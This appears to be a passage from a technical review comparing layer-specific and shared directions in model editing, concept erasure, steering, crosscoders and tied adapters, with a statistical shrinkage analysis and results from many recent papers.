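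MEMIT gives each layer a different weight update because the layers have different keys, but all the updates aim at the same target. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) notes that the vector written at each layer therefore has the same direction and differs only in length. MEMIT remeasures the remaining gap to the target before each write, so this is exactly true only if earlier writes arrive undistorted. So for any one fact, MEMIT comes close to using one direction, with its own strength at each layer.

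Spreading the change over several layers helps when there are many facts to edit. Meng and colleagues made 10,000 edits to GPT-J with MEMIT, which edits several layers, and with ROME, which edits one. The new answer was more probable than the old one on 98.9% of edited prompts and 88.6% of rephrased ones with MEMIT, but on only about 50% of both with ROME. ROME did well up to about ten edits, and with few edits it generalized better to rephrasings than MEMIT. The gap at 10,000 edits doesn't come only from the number of layers, because ROME made the edits one after another and MEMIT made them all at once. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied both methods one fact at a time, and the model still forgot almost three times as many earlier edits with ROME as with MEMIT.

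*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that ROME and MEMIT work similarly inside the model. In GPT-2 XL, ROME amplified the signal 35-fold at the one layer it edits, while MEMIT made smaller changes at each of the several layers it edits. With both methods, later attention layers added far more to the residual stream than in the unedited model.

### Why part of the change never arrives

In real models, a substantial part of the shortfall remains after the last edit. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DOW-KE*, found that about 33% remained in Llama 3 8B with AlphaEdit, a variant of MEMIT that restricts updates to protect existing knowledge. Each layer added only about half of the intended change, because its update also had to preserve other facts. Later layers then altered the direction of what it added.

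In *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this turning for MEMIT in the same model by comparing the change made at each layer with the resulting change at layer 8, where the target lies. The table also shows how much of the shortfall remained after each layer's edit.

| | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the change made and the change at layer 8 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
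| Shortfall left, MEMIT | 96% | 91% | 83% | 69% | 36% |
| Shortfall left, without dividing by the layers to go | 119% | 90% | 74% | 56% | 23% |

The early layers contribute so little because their changes arrive poorly aligned with the remaining shortfall. If a change arrives at a cosine of 0.34 to the shortfall, even the best possible length leaves √(1 − 0.34²), or 94%, of it. At that cosine, a change that arrives with more than 0.68 times the length of the shortfall increases it, which is probably what happened at layer 4 in the version without division.

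Liu and colleagues prove that a change made at an earlier layer reaches the target layer in the intended direction only if the layers in between stretch or shrink that direction without turning it. The direction must therefore be an eigenvector of those layers' combined Jacobian, with a positive eigenvalue. There is no particular reason to expect this, because the layers after the target largely determine the direction. The same condition would apply to a steering direction taken from a late layer and added at an earlier one, if the aim were to reproduce it at the late layer.

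### Giving each layer its own target

In *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested what each layer's share of the full change does by itself. They put the share directly into the MLP's output, which avoids any error in the weight update. At the first edited layer, the probability of the new answer rose by less than 0.1 in all three models. When they optimized a separate target for each layer, it rose by nearly 1 at every layer. Some of this difference is due to size, because with five layers to edit, the first layer's share is a fifth as long as the full change.

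Li and colleagues also found that few layers needed editing once each had its own target. In Llama 3 8B, finding a target took 25 optimization steps at layer 4, 11 at layer 5, fewer than one on average at layer 6 and none after that. Their method, BLUE, therefore edits only the first and last layers of the range and optimizes a separate target for each.

Liu and colleagues argue that targets optimized separately for each layer may be incompatible, because many different vectors at a layer can produce the same answer. Their method, forward replay, optimizes a target only at the first layer, then runs the model forward from it and uses the stream at each later layer as that layer's target. The table compares the methods after editing 2,000 facts in Llama 3 8B in a single batch. CounterFact contains invented facts, and zsRE contains real questions and answers.

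| Method | CounterFact, edited prompts | CounterFact, rephrased | CounterFact, unrelated prompts unchanged | zsRE, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 only | 59.7% | 21.0% | 80.5% | 59.0% |
| MEMIT, layers 4–8, one target | 94.3% | 48.0% | 77.5% | 72.6% |
| BLUE, layers 4 and 8, own targets | 96.9% | 60.1% | 81.0% | 78.2% |
| Forward replay, layers 4–8, own targets | 99.8% | 61.0% | 82.7% | 84.3% |

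The second and fourth rows come close to a direct comparison of shared and separate directions, which is missing for steering. Both methods edit the same layers and calculate the weight updates in the same way, but forward replay gives each layer its own direction, and its accuracy on rephrased prompts was 12 to 13 points higher. Forward replay with five layers also beat BLUE with two, so editing fewer layers is not better in itself.

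However, forward replay also came closer to making the full intended change, leaving only 3% of it undone compared with MEMIT's 36%, which may partly explain its better results. To test whether stronger updates alone would be enough, Chen and colleagues scaled AlphaEdit's updates. Stronger updates worked better on edited and rephrased prompts but did more damage to unrelated facts, and the best overall score, 86.9, came at 0.9 times the normal strength.

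Their own method, DOW-KE, jointly trains what all the layers write, using the final answer as the objective. It keeps the part of the update that determines which inputs trigger the edit. On the same benchmark it scored 90.8. In a version tuned to damage unrelated facts about as much as an AlphaEdit baseline, joint training raised success on rephrased prompts from 90.1% to 95.6%. Joint training changes more than the directions, but this is the best evidence in factual editing that layer-specific changes generalize better when damage to unrelated facts is about equal.

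Forward replay's advantage did not carry over to edits made in sequence. Chen and colleagues made 2,000 edits in 20 batches on three models and two datasets. Forward replay scored lower than AlphaEdit in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, while BLUE scored higher than AlphaEdit in five. DOW-KE had the highest score in five. So a separate target for each layer doesn't always improve the results, which also depend on how the targets are obtained.

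Other successors have moved even further from a shared direction. *Hierarchical Orthogonal Residual Spread for Precise Massive Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the vectors for neighbouring layers orthogonal so that they do not duplicate one another. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) found that editing a single fixed layer worked worst, editing a layer chosen by an algorithm worked better, and editing that layer together with its neighbours worked best.

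All of this concerns individual facts. Each edit has its own direction and acts mainly on one subject, whereas a steering vector for refusal or sarcasm has to work on almost any prompt. Fitting a direction closely to one fact at each layer is therefore less likely to cause harmful overfitting.

### Damage from many edits in a row

Edits accumulate in the weights as pushes accumulate in the stream. Li and colleagues found that after 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, MEMIT destroyed almost all of the model's general abilities, measured on six language tasks. The model kept these abilities when BLUE edited two layers with a separate target for each. BLUE's average improvement of 35.6% over existing methods comes largely from cases like this. BLUE changed little with AlphaEdit on GPT-J, which was already stable.

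Repeated edits can make the weights much larger. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), the norm of one edited matrix in GPT-J rose from 106 to 20,947 over 10,000 edits without protection. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) keeps the direction of each new value vector but resets its length to a reference from the original model. With this change, editing continued through about 20,000 single edits on each of two datasets without clear deterioration. This suggests that much of the damage comes from the length of the value vectors rather than their direction.

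*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the principal axes of variation in a model's activations drift rapidly as edits accumulate, especially those with little variation. A steering direction computed before a long series of edits may therefore fit the edited model poorly.

Some damage doesn't show up in ordinary accuracy tests. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that 1,000 MEMIT edits made a model worse at weighing evidence but only lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 62.8% to between 57% and 61%. Applying only one layer's update, or every layer's except one, caused much less of this harm than applying them all, so the layers' updates act together in their side effects too. With AlphaEdit, MMLU accuracy dropped to 27.5%, close to the 25% expected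 from guessing, although Li and colleagues had found that it preserved general abilities well after 3,000 edits. Differences in the models or batch sizes may explain the conflicting results.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

ROME and MEMIT choose their layers by causal tracing. This method adds noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer predicts the correct answer, then restores the original activations at a few layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. The layers where restoration recovers the most probability seem to carry the fact, so they looked like the right ones to edit.

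Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work better at the layers where causal tracing locates a fact. Across 652 facts in GPT-J, they found almost no relationship. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits worked slightly worse for facts that tracing placed there, with a correlation of −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

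ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the 94.7% of variation explained presumably comes from poor results at the last layer. The figure does not mean that success depends on finding the right layer. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, although only some do, and that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They repeated the test with four variants of the task, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

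Later work partly agrees. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) found that one layer was the best choice for most facts, and estimated which layer that was from gradients rather than causal tracing. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) used causal tracing to study general rules, such as a formula with its description and worked instances. Tracing placed formulas and descriptions in early layers and instances in middle ones, so the method calculates a separate update for each group of layers. Hase and colleagues studied only simple facts, and tracing might be more useful when different forms of the same knowledge are in different layers.

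### Erasing a concept at every depth

Concept erasure tries to remove all the information about a concept that a linear classifier could use. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when all groups have the same average activation. For two groups, this means that the difference in means, d, has to become zero. Ablating d achieves this, but LEACE does it with the smallest average change to the activations:

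x becomes x − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d] d

Here μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together. Both methods subtract a multiple of d, but LEACE accounts for correlations when calculating that multiple. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two methods are the same when the activations average zero and their coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE, after rescaling the activations to have this form, removes at most one direction for a concept with two values.

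A shared direction can't generally erase a concept this completely at every layer, because it misses part of the signal wherever the feature's direction has changed. Separate directions from the unedited model can also fail, because each erasure changes what later layers receive. Suppose the difference in the unedited model is (1, 0) at the first layer, which adds (0, 1) to make it (1, 1) at the second. If (1, 0) is erased at the first layer and that layer still adds (0, 1), the second layer receives (0, 1). Ablating the old direction, (1, 1), then leaves (−0.5, 0.5), so the concept is still readable.

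Concept scrubbing avoids this by fitting each layer's eraser with the earlier erasers already applied, as sequential estimation does for steering vectors. The paper argues that erasers fitted separately to the unedited model may fail, but doesn't measure how often they fail.

The experiments erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of seven Llama and Pythia models. The table gives the prediction error in bits per byte for three of these models. SAL is an older eraser that does not adjust for correlations between coordinates, and the last row is a baseline that uses only token frequencies.

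| | Llama 7B | Llama 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Removing the same number of random directions at every layer did almost no harm, so the models seem to depend on the directions that carry information about parts of speech. But SAL did far more damage than LEACE, although both remove all linear information about parts of speech. Much of SAL's effect must therefore come from removing other information. The same may be true of LEACE in Pythia 12B, where the edited model predicted text worse than the baseline that ignores context.

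## Is a shared direction better because it is a form of regularization?

Regularization limits what a method can fit, which lowers accuracy somewhat on the training data but can improve results on new data. Sharing one direction across layers is one such limit. In a model with 32 layers, separate directions have 32 times as many numbers to set as a shared one. This extra freedom lets them fit real differences between layers, but may also let them fit chance patterns in the training prompts. For example, if the harmful prompts in a small set happen to be longer than the harmless ones, the directions will partly represent length.

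Regularization is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is weak. Averaging over layers removes only the errors that differ between layers, and most errors caused by the particular choice of prompts probably affect many layers alike. Tying the weights of trained adapters across layers has mostly saved parameters without improving results on new examples. Building each layer's direction from a shared basis has greatly improved crosscoders, but perhaps not by limiting what they could fit.

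### When averaging beats separate estimates

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off exactly. Suppose each of n layers has a best direction, which is the sum of a part common to all the layers and a deviation specific to that layer. The deviations average to zero across the layers, and their mean squared length is β². The prompts give only a noisy estimate of each best direction. The noise has an expected squared length of σ² at every layer and a correlation of ρ between any two layers.

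Using each layer's own estimate gives an expected squared error of σ². Using the average of all n estimates at every layer gives

β² + σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The β² is bias, because the average misses whatever is peculiar to each layer. The rest is the noise that remains after averaging. The average has the smaller error when

β² < σ²(1 − ρ)(n − 1) / n

The right-hand side measures how much the noise varies from layer to layer. Averaging therefore helps when the best directions vary less between layers than the errors in estimating them do. Averaging does not reduce an error that is the same at every layer.

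With 16 layers and σ² = 1, averaging reduces the expected error when β² is below 0.94 if the errors at different layers are independent, but only when β² is below 0.094 if their correlation is 0.9. If β² is 0.3, for example, averaging reduces the expected error from 1 to 0.36 with independent errors but raises it to 1.21 with a correlation of 0.9. At that correlation, averaging would only reduce the error to 0.91 even if all 16 layers had the same best direction.

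The errors at different layers are likely to be highly correlated because every layer's estimate comes from the same prompts, passing through one residual stream. A difference-in-means vector follows d_{l+1} = d_l + g_l, and so does its error. If layer 5 adds a component that depends on prompt length, the skip connection carries it to every later layer. If each layer adds independent noise of the same size, the errors at layers 10 and 20 have a correlation of √(10/20), or 0.71, and those at layers 20 and 22 have a correlation of 0.95. The skip connection also keeps the best directions similar across layers, so β² and its threshold tend to be small in the same parts of a model.

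Measurements of drift give a rough idea of which side of the threshold real directions fall on. For best directions of length 1 with an average cosine of c between layers, the condition becomes

1 − c < σ²(1 − ρ)

In Henry's study, directions computed from two halves of the data had an average cosine of 0.970 across seven models. That implies a σ² of about 0.015 for a direction computed from all of the roughly 250 sentence pairs. Neighbouring layers at the ends of Henry's zones had an average cosine of 0.83, so 1 − c is about 0.17, which is about ten times too large for averaging to help, even with independent errors. The ratio is approximate because the two averages cover different sets of models and layers, but the gap is wide.

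Noise matters more with fewer prompts. Jalal-Kamali computed each direction for clarifying questions from only 50 requests, and the directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.82, which implies a σ² of about 0.22. With that much noise, averaging would help if the layers' best directions had an average cosine above 0.78 and their errors were independent. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, the average cosine would have to be above 0.98.

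These examples suggest testing sharing with different numbers of prompts. The noise σ² shrinks as prompts are added, but β² does not, so if sharing works as regularization, its advantage should be largest with ten or twenty prompts and disappear with thousands. The refusal replication on Llama-3.1-8B used only one set of requests, so its results can't show this trend.

The model is heavily simplified. It scores a direction by its distance from the best one, although quite different directions can steer equally well. It also assumes that noise is the only source of error in an estimate. That is more reasonable for difference-in-means vectors than for trained ones, because joint training can fit any accidental pattern in the training data that lowers its loss. If sharing does act as regularization, it should matter most for jointly trained vectors.

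### A borrowed direction averages nothing

A borrowed direction, such as layer 12's in the refusal replication, keeps all the noise in its own layer's estimate and adds the mismatch between layers. In the model above, its expected squared error at another layer is

σ² + 2β²n / (n − 1)

This is at least as large as the σ² of the other layer's own estimate. Cancelling noise therefore can't explain why layer 12's direction worked at least as well as 32 separate ones, or why the borrowed directions in Arditi and colleagues' study worked so well. Choosing a layer with an unusually good estimate could explain both.

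Vu and Nguyen's rule of taking the most typical direction comes closer to averaging. It tends to exclude estimates with unusual errors, but the chosen direction still has the errors of the layer it came from. A test of the regularization hypothesis would ablate or add a pooled direction, such as the average over all layers, and compare it with both the borrowed direction and the separate ones.

### Sharing part of the way

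Sharing doesn't have to be all or nothing. One can move each layer's estimate x_l part of the way toward the average x̄:

(1 − λ)x_l + λx̄

Statisticians call this shrinkage. Setting λ to 0 keeps the separate estimates, and setting it to 1 uses the average everywhere. If T stands for the threshold σ²(1 − ρ)(n − 1)/n, the best value in the model is

λ = T / (T + β²)

In the example with β² = 0.3 and a correlation of 0.9, the best λ is 0.24. It gives an error of 0.98, compared with 1 for separate estimates and 1.21 for the average. With the right λ, partial sharing is never worse than either extreme, but when the errors are this strongly correlated, it is only slightly better than the better of the two.

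James and Stein proved in 1961 that, for estimating three or more unknown means at once, a suitable shrinkage estimator has a lower expected squared error than the raw measurements, whatever the true means are (*Cluster-Seeking James-Stein Estimators*, 2016). Their estimator shrinks toward zero. *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019) derives a version that shrinks toward a common mean, and notes that there is little reason to shrink when the estimates are widely spread compared with the noise. *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) gives a general recipe for calculating the amount of shrinkage from the data, without knowing the true values.

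These standard formulas assume independent errors, so they can be badly wrong for layers. In the example, the estimates would have a mean squared spread of 0.39 around their average, while independent errors with σ² = 1 would alone produce a spread of 0.94. Under a formula that assumes independence, all the differences between layers would count as noise and every layer would use the average, which raises the error from 1 to 1.21. It would be safer to resample the prompts many times and measure how much the differences between layers change, which estimates T directly.

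The layers' directions could also be shrunk toward a target other than their average. *Quickest Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams Using the James-Stein Estimator* (2024) points out that estimates can be shrunk toward any linear subspace, and that the improvement is largest when the target is close to the truth. For personas, whose direction turned sharply at one attention layer, a sensible target would be one average for the layers before the turn and another for the layers after it. More generally, the target could be the best fit from a small shared basis of k directions. Each layer would then keep only part of what the basis couldn't reproduce.

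One could also shrink a layer's direction toward that of a single neighbouring layer. *Tuning-Free Covariance-Aware Sequential Shrinkage for Multi-Source Estimation* (2026) analyses shrinking one dataset's estimate toward another's. Doing so is likely to work better than shrinking toward zero when the second dataset is large enough and the two true values are closer to each other than the first is to zero. For two directions of equal length, the second condition means a cosine above 0.5, and the directions of neighbouring layers usually exceed that. But a neighbouring layer is much less useful than a second dataset, because its estimate comes from the same prompts.

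### A shared basis for crosscoder features

*fmxcoders*, from May 2026, is the closest controlled test of partial sharing. It compares standard crosscoders, which set a feature's vectors at different layers independently, with a version that builds those vectors from common parts. It trains both kinds on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. Every crosscoder has 16,384 features and covers eight neighbouring layers in the middle of the model.

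They began by measuring how many layers a feature depends on. They set the input from one layer to zero, recorded the average relative change S_l in the feature's activation, and repeated this for each layer. They call the following ratio functional coherence:

Σ_l S_l / max_l S_l

The ratio is 1 if only one layer matters and 8 if all eight matter equally. For example, if removing one layer changes the activation by 80%, removing either of two others changes it by 40%, and removing any of the rest has no effect, the ratio is 2. Standard crosscoder features averaged about 2. The same calculation with the lengths of the decoder vectors gave more than 7, so a feature can write substantially to a layer that has almost no influence on whether it activates. In a crosscoder of the new kind, features that depended on many layers tended to respond to a meaning, such as US states or verbs of advocacy,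 while features that depended on a single layer responded to things like digits and closing brackets.

The new version differs from a standard crosscoder in two ways. One is the shared basis. In its simpler form, the vector for feature i at layer l is

Σ_r U_ir V_lr w_r

All features and layers share the directions w_r. U_ir and V_lr are the weights on direction r for feature i and layer l. The main results use a more flexible form, in which the same layer pattern can act differently for different features.

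The other change is random masking. During training, each layer's input has a 5% chance of being set to zero, but the crosscoder still has to reconstruct all eight layers. A feature that depends on one layer fails whenever that layer is missing, so training favours features that draw on several layers.

To compare the features, the researchers used six text classification tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news story. For each task, they chose the single feature that best separated the classes and tested it on new examples. The table gives the average F1, a score out of 100 that is lowered by both missed examples and false alarms.

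| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Shared basis | Shared basis and masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

In the paper's headline results, the shared basis raised F1 by 10 to 30 points over standard crosscoders and cut reconstruction error by 25% to 50%, without any masking. Adding masking lowered F1 by 5 to 9 points and raised reconstruction error slightly. In Gemma, separate SAEs still reconstructed the activations best, with an error of 1.58, compared with 2.03 for the shared basis and 3.29 for the standard crosscoder.

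Masking was needed for the features to depend on more layers. In Pythia-410M, masking and the shared basis together roughly doubled functional coherence, but neither had much effect alone. As the chance of masking increased from 0 to 10%, coherence rose steadily to about 4 while F1 fell by up to 14 points, so no single version of the method had both the full gain in F1 and the doubled coherence. A language model judged that the method with both changes produced 3 to 13 times as many features with a clear shared meaning as a standard crosscoder did, but that comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

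It is doubtful that the shared basis helped by limiting what the crosscoder could fit. The researchers gave both kinds of crosscoder the same total number of parameters, so the shared basis had to be very large. In Pythia-410M, each feature in the standard crosscoder has 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 decoder parameters. In the main version with a shared basis, each feature has 302 × 27 = 8,154 parameters of its own, which act through the factors that all features share.

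Smaller bases restricted the features but performed worse. Cutting the number of parameters to an eighth raised the reconstruction error by about 40% in the simpler form and 160% in the flexible one. F1 also fell. Without masking, coherence stayed between about 1.5 and 2.1 at every basis size.

The benefit may instead come from how the crosscoder learns. With a shared basis, an adjustment that improves a feature at one layer also changes its vectors at other layers, which the researchers suggest helps features spread. Overfitting probably did not cause the standard crosscoder's poor results, since training used 300 to 500 million tokens. Masking, a more conventional regularizer than a shared basis, lowered the scores on new examples.

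These results are only an analogy for steering. A steering direction usually comes from a few dozen or a few hundred prompts, so overfitting is a much greater danger. A shared basis can also learn from thousands of features how directions tend to change between layers, whereas someone estimating one steering direction has only that one feature. And a good classifier need not be a good steering vector. In Kaneko and colleagues' experiments, crosscoders always steered better than separate SAEs, but here they had a lower F1 in three of the four models. The study trained each version only once per model.

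A steering method could use the idea more directly by learning a basis from many concepts and then fitting only a few weights for each new concept. With few prompts, this would be a real restriction on the fit, and its value would depend on whether the directions for new concepts change between layers in the same way as those used to learn the basis.

Regularization has improved steering in at least one experiment, though without any sharing between layers. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) penalized large weights in SAEs trained on one layer of the small model Pythia-70M. When they trained again from a different random start, about 35% of features reappeared, compared with under 2% without the penalty. Steering with a randomly chosen feature shifted the text toward the concept in that feature's description in 13.0% of attempts,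 up from 6.3% without the penalty.

Much of that improvement may come from discarding features. The penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 features in use, and Jedryszek and Crook think that a smaller SAE without the penalty would probably learn similar ones. They also excluded 115 of the 300 sampled features because those features had no valid description. Counting them as failures would have made the success rate 8.0%.

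### Adapters tied across layers

Trained adapters allow a more direct test of whether sharing parameters improves results on new data. LoRA changes a weight matrix W by adding the product BA of two thin matrices, and each layer normally has its own A and B. *Tied-LoRA* (Renduchintala, Konuk and Kuchaiev, 2023) uses the same A and B at every layer. In one version, each layer can also rescale the result with its own vectors.

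The table shows their results for Llama 2 7B on test examples from the same tasks as the training data. Each version uses the width of A and B that worked best for it. The tasks are scored on different scales, but higher is always better.

| Task | Separate adapters | Same adapter at every layer | Same adapter, rescaled by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing dialogues | 40.76 | 40.62 | 39.71 |
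| Grade-school mathematics | 32.75 | 30.33 | 31.77 |
| Choosing a plausible ending | 91.97 | 91.75 | 91.90 |
| German-to-English translation | 41.30 | 41.37 | 41.37 |
| Answering from a passage | 88.52 | 88.22 | 88.49 |

Sharing reduced performance only a little, considering that a fully shared adapter has one thirty-second as many parameters as separate adapters of the same width. The only task it improved was translation, by less than a tenth of a point. In a second model, with 2 billion parameters, separate adapters were best on all five tasks.

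The pattern across tasks also doesn't look like regularization. Regularization should help most where there is little training data, but sharing improved results only on the largest dataset, which had over 206,000 translation examples. On mathematics, with about 8,500 examples in total, full sharing lowered the score by 2.4 points. Mathematics may simply need a larger change to the model, as Renduchintala and colleagues suggest. They also stopped training early to prevent overfitting, which may have left less overfitting for sharing to reduce.

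They then compared a shared adapter with an adapter of the same size at a single layer, trying nine layers in turn. The shared adapter beat the best single-layer adapter on four of the five tasks, including mathematics, where it scored 27.1 against 19.6. On summarization, the adapter at layer 8 was slightly better. Applying one small change at every layer can therefore work better than applying it at only one.

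A shared adapter is still only loosely comparable to a shared steering direction, because what it adds depends on the activation it receives. The adapters in this study also changed the queries, keys and values inside attention, so they shared the directions they read from the residual stream but didn't write to it directly.

Parameter count and sharing changed together in those experiments. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) separated them. Its method, TinyLoRA, breaks each weight matrix down into its main directions and trains only a short vector that controls how to recombine them. Several matrices can use the same vector. Training 13 numbers with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for training the whole model.

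Such extreme sharing clearly can work, but sharing generally did worse than not sharing when the number of trained parameters was equal. Morris and colleagues tested this on grade-school mathematics with two 3-billion-parameter models, comparing larger sets of numbers shared by many matrices with smaller sets that each matrix had to itself. They recommend reducing the vector to a single number per matrix before sharing anything. When sharing was unavoidable, it worked better among matrices at a similar depth than among matrices of the same type, such as the query matrices of nearby layers.

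TinyLoRA doesn't share directions either. Each matrix has its own main directions, so the same trained number has a different effect in each. The result is evidence against sharing as a way to use a fixed number of parameters, but a shared direction in the residual stream could behave differently.

### Models that share all their weights

The claim that sharing across layers acts as regularization is older than steering. *ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a version of the language model BERT that uses the same weights at every layer. The paper says that this and its other method of saving parameters act as regularization and help with generalization. *AutoTrans* (2020) later cited *ALBERT* as having shown that sharing between layers can regularize training.

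The paper's own comparison doesn't support this. The table gives average scores on five language-understanding tasks for 12-layer models at two token embedding sizes.

| Weights shared across layers | Embedding size 768 | Embedding size 128 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 81.6 |
| Attention only | 81.6 | 81.7 |
| MLPs only | 79.5 | 80.2 |
| All | 79.8 | 80.1 |

Sharing all the weights lowered the average by 1.5 to 2.5 points, mostly from sharing the MLP weights. Sharing only the attention weights made no real difference with the smaller embeddings. Lan and colleagues also tried sharing within groups of layers, and smaller groups did better.

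Overfitting wasn't a problem in these models. The largest ones still hadn't overfitted after a million training steps, and removing dropout, a standard regularizer, improved their results. The largest ALBERT model beat the largest BERT, averaging 88.7 against 85.2, but its layers were four times as wide. Sharing saved enough parameters to offset the extra width.

There is some evidence on the other side. According to Lan and colleagues, Dehghani and colleagues found in 2018 that a transformer with shared layers did better than an ordinary one at language modelling and subject-verb agreement. But both studies trained whole models from scratch, whereas a steering direction has to fit a model whose layers already differ.

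### Do fewer parameters generalize better?

Even without tying, training fewer parameters doesn't reliably improve results on new data. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on others. Training 50,000 carefully chosen parameters gave 74.4% on grade-school problems, compared with 73.8% for full LoRA. On competition problems, the scores were 35.0% and 32.5%. The paper suggests that concentrating the changes acts as implicit regularization, but the difference on the competition set is only one problem out of 40. Training randomly chosen parameters barely improved the model, which suggests that the choice of parameters mattered more than their number.

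Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *Strategic Over-Parameterization for Generalizable Low-Rank Adaptation*, giving LoRA extra parameters during training and then folding them into an adapter of the usual size. This consistently beat ordinary LoRA on language understanding, dialogue, arithmetic and programming. As with the crosscoders, the arrangement of parameters during training can matter as much as the method's final capacity.

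Adding layers has less consistent effects. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), training a LoRA adapter on the MLP of a single early layer of Llama-3.1-8B raised the share of held-out prompts solved from 27.8% to between 95% and 100%. Adapters at 17 or all 32 layers did not consistently do better.

Simplicity makes stronger mathematical guarantees possible. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) trained adapters for models that classify answers as safe or unsafe, and used a type of theorem that gives an upper limit on the error rate on new examples. The limit depends on the training error and on the number of bits needed to describe the adapter per training example. Anything that shortens the description, including sharing, lowers the limit as long as the training error doesn't rise too much.

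Their simplest adapter trains as little as one number per layer, which all the adapted matrices in that layer share. The layers share only the scale for rounding those numbers. For an 8-billion-parameter model, sharing the scale reduced the description from 576 bits to 80. On a dataset of about 300,000 examples, the theorem then guaranteed, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 17% to 23%, depending on the model. For ordinary LoRA, which trains a separate adapter for every matrix, the limit was 100%, which guarantees nothing.

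Yet on new examples from that dataset, the simplest adapter's measured error rate was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than ordinary LoRA's, mostly because the adapter was so constrained. A simpler method can be more predictable on new data and still do worse there. Similarly, a shared steering direction might lose less of its effect than separate directions when the prompts change, but still have a smaller effect on both the old and new prompts.

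## What else could explain the difference?

In the refusal replication on Llama-3.1-8B, removing layer 12's direction at every layer lowered the refusal score more than removing each layer's own direction. Regularization is a poor explanation, because using layer 12's direction at other layers doesn't average out any noise. At least five other explanations are possible. The experimenter may have picked an unusually good shared direction. Early layers may not represent refusal yet, which would make their own directions useless. Removing many directions may damage the model more than removing one. Removing a shared direction may stop later layers from writing the signal back. The two methods may also differ in total strength. The replication can't distinguish these explanations, but a larger experiment could, because each implies different results.

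### Choosing the best of many directions

Researchers usually select a shared direction from many candidates but use separate directions without any such selection. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate for each layer at several token positions and tested them all on 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts. They rejected candidates that didn't cause refusals when added, that changed predictions on harmless prompts too much when ablated, or that came from the last fifth of the layers. From the rest, they chose the one whose ablation reduced refusal most. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, also searches over layers and strengths for a single best direction.

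Some of the best-scoring direction's lead may be luck. If the directions from 32 layers all work equally well, but their validation scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best score will be about 10 points above the average by chance. That lead will vanish on new prompts. If some layers do have better directions, the lead will last.

For refusal, the differences between layers seem real. The replication's strongest direction was at layer 12, the same layer Arditi and colleagues had chosen by a different rule in the earlier Llama-3 8B. *COSMIC* (2025), another method for choosing refusal directions, selected the same layer and token position in 10 of 12 cases even after a system prompt made the models refuse every validation prompt.

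A poor choice of layer can be costly. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, steered five behaviours in three models, trying 22 layers and five strengths for each. For hallucination in Gemma-2-9B, the best layer raised the share of intended answers from 32% to 96%, while a layer chosen by a cheaper rule reached only 72%. (Each figure comes from 50 test questions, so it is imprecise.)

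The best layer in one model may not work in another, even if both were trained the same way. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) applied Arditi and colleagues' filters to 112 combinations of layer and token position in twelve identically trained models, and no combination passed in all twelve.

If selection explains the gap, the shared direction should lose its lead when it is taken from a randomly chosen layer, or when the separate directions get as much tuning. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) shows that such tuning is feasible. It ablated a separate refusal direction at each of the 62 layers of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. It divided the layers into 14 groups and tuned a separate ablation strength for each group over 500 trials, but did not compare the result with a shared direction.

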